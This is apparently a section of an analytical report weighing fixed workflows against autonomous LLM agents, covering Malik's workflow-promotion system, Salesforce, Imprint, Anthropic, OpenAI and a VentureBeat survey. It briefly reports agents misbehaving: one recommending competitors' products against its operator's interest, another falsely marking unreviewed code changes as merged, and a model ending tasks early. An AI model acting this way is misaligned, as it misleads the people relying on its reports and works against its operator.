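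When a workflow fails, the system returns it to an earlier form. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the deterministic workflow could no longer parse it. The system returned that step to a model that could parse the new format, and later promoted the workflow again.

Over eight months, deterministic workflows went from handling almost no incidents to about 45% of them. Hybrids handled another 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by around 40%.

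The new mix of workflows is enough to explain a saving of this size. At the midpoints of Malik's ranges, an agent run uses 30,000 tokens, a hybrid run 3,000 and a deterministic run none. The new mix would average 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens per incident, 72% less than before.

The effect on quality is less certain. Malik reports that wrongly triggered repairs stayed below 5% and that the time to resolve incidents fell from hours to minutes. As the paper acknowledges, these figures come from one organisation, with no controlled comparison. The deterministic workflows also handled the most familiar incidents, so a high success rate wouldn't show that they could replace the agent on less familiar ones. Malik, the paper's only author, works for the company that runs the system.

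Malik argues that promotion never makes the system less safe, because fixed code is easier to check and reproduce. That depends on whether the original runs were correct. Suppose the shop's agent had sent ten partial refunds to the credit card only because it came first on file. If no test or employee noticed, the runs would count as successful and identical, and promotion would hard-code the agent's mistake as `payments[0]`. Nothing would then trigger a demotion, because the payments would keep going through. Even after 50 independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is almost 6%.

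### Companies that added fixed steps

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, moved its agents towards fixed control by introducing Agent Script, a language for writing rules into agents on its Agentforce platform (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce says the model chose every action in the earlier version, so the same request could take different routes. Even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls. The company also says that an auditor who asks why a loan application took a particular route won't accept "the agent decided" as an explanation.

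In the new version, code runs some steps without calling the model and can hide a tool until certain conditions hold. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the model can't see the transfer tool until code has validated the accounts and the amount. Salesforce warns developers not to let the model set the variable that unlocks the tool, since that would bring back the uncertainty. Fixed code can also behave in ways developers don't expect. For example, if an agent displays a tool's output directly to the user, the platform skips any checks the developer placed after the model's turn.

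Salesforce gives similar reasons elsewhere. In *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, the company says its first agents didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes a senior marketing executive who said the company had been more confident in these models a year earlier. Salesforce Ben, a site about the company's products, quotes a Salesforce representative who said 90% consistency is not good enough in finance or healthcare.

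One of Salesforce's own examples shows the limits of strict rules. *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how a service agent with broad instructions began to recommend competitors' software. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, but then it could no longer help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company solved this with a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. It expects its scripts to become more flexible as agents improve.

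These accounts make it plausible that prompts alone were too unreliable for some customers. But Salesforce sells the scripting tools it recommends, and it does not report success rates for the same tasks before and after the change. Its examples also compare scripts only with prompts, so they provide no evidence about an agent trained on a customer's procedure.

*Building an internal agent* describes a smaller example, an internal tool at the company Imprint that marked messages in a chat channel once the code changes they linked to had been merged. The agent usually worked, but it sometimes marked changes that still needed a review, so nobody looked at them. The developer replaced the model's control with a Python script that could still call a model where necessary.

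Imprint still starts every workflow with a model in control and rewrites it as code if it proves too slow or unreliable. Malik's system instead turns a procedure into code only after the agent has performed it reliably. Both approaches make sense because code can preserve a good procedure that an agent has found, and it can also fix an agent's errors when someone already knows the right procedure.

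### Companies that removed fixed steps

Developers of coding and research agents describe removing structure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context periodically.

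*A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on Anthropic's work, reports that a later model, Opus 4.5, could build an application in one continuous session, and that with Opus 4.6 the engineers could also stop dividing the work into sprints. But the same line of work had also involved adding structure. An Anthropic engineer recounts that better prompts and harness design had improved results up to a point, and that going further required a new design with several agents. The useful amount of structure depends on the model and the task, and can increase as well as decrease.

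Burleigh (2026) spent months building a rigid pipeline for online research, then rebuilt it over a weekend with four command-line tools and a few prompts in Claude Code. The simpler version performed just as well, so the clearest gain was in development time. This is one developer's experience with a personal tool, and the second version benefited from what Burleigh had learned from the first. Claude Code also has an extensive harness, so Burleigh had replaced a personal workflow with a general-purpose agent and the code that Anthropic maintains around it.

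Martin (2025) makes a broader argument based on Sutton's bitter lesson, comparing the structure that developers impose on models to the hand-designed visual features that later limited what computer vision systems could learn. The comparison suggests that a workflow may hold back a stronger model, but a company can't use it to determine whether its workflow is already holding back its current model.

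OpenAI went further with Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Its developers trained it end to end by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, one of them says such training will probably be a critical part of building the most powerful agents. The product's popularity shows that people found it useful, but not that it would beat a good fixed workflow built on the same model.

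Each company's account also fits what it sells. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models and benefit when customers rely on those models for more decisions, while Salesforce sells a platform for controlling models. The companies' tasks also differ in how easily mistakes can be caught or reversed. A programmer can test code before using it, and a reader can check a research report, but a bank may not be able to recover a mistaken transfer. Each company could be right about its own products even if they don't agree on a general rule.

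### What the fall from 75% to 56% measures

Confidence in agents also appeared to drop in a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports results from 140 people surveyed in August 2026. Among those whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% said they already allow some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or are working to allow this within a year, compared with 75% in July.

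The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for certain low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The question was about permission to release changes, not about how agents choose their steps. The shop, for example, would be asked whether a new version of its refund system could go live after passing automated tests, without an employee's approval. It could answer yes for a state machine and no for a trained agent, or the reverse. The fall therefore doesn't show that companies are returning to fixed workflows.

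The drop between the July and August surveys may not show that companies changed their minds, because the surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53% against 44%), although the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb takes the fall within that group as a sign of a real shift within the surveyed organisations, but the surveys didn't follow the same organisations over time.

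The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. That would be remarkably fast adoption, which is a reason to suspect that the two groups differed. Only about 118 August respondents came from organisations that use agents, so the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points even in a random sample. VentureBeat produces the survey and publishes articles about it, so it has an interest in striking results.

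Failures that internal tests miss are one plausible reason for caution. In the survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that an agent or other language model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers at least once in the previous year. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a company with one failure in 100 releases would count the same as a company with 50. The question also covers both fixed workflows that use a model and agents that choose their own steps, so the answers don't show which failed more often.
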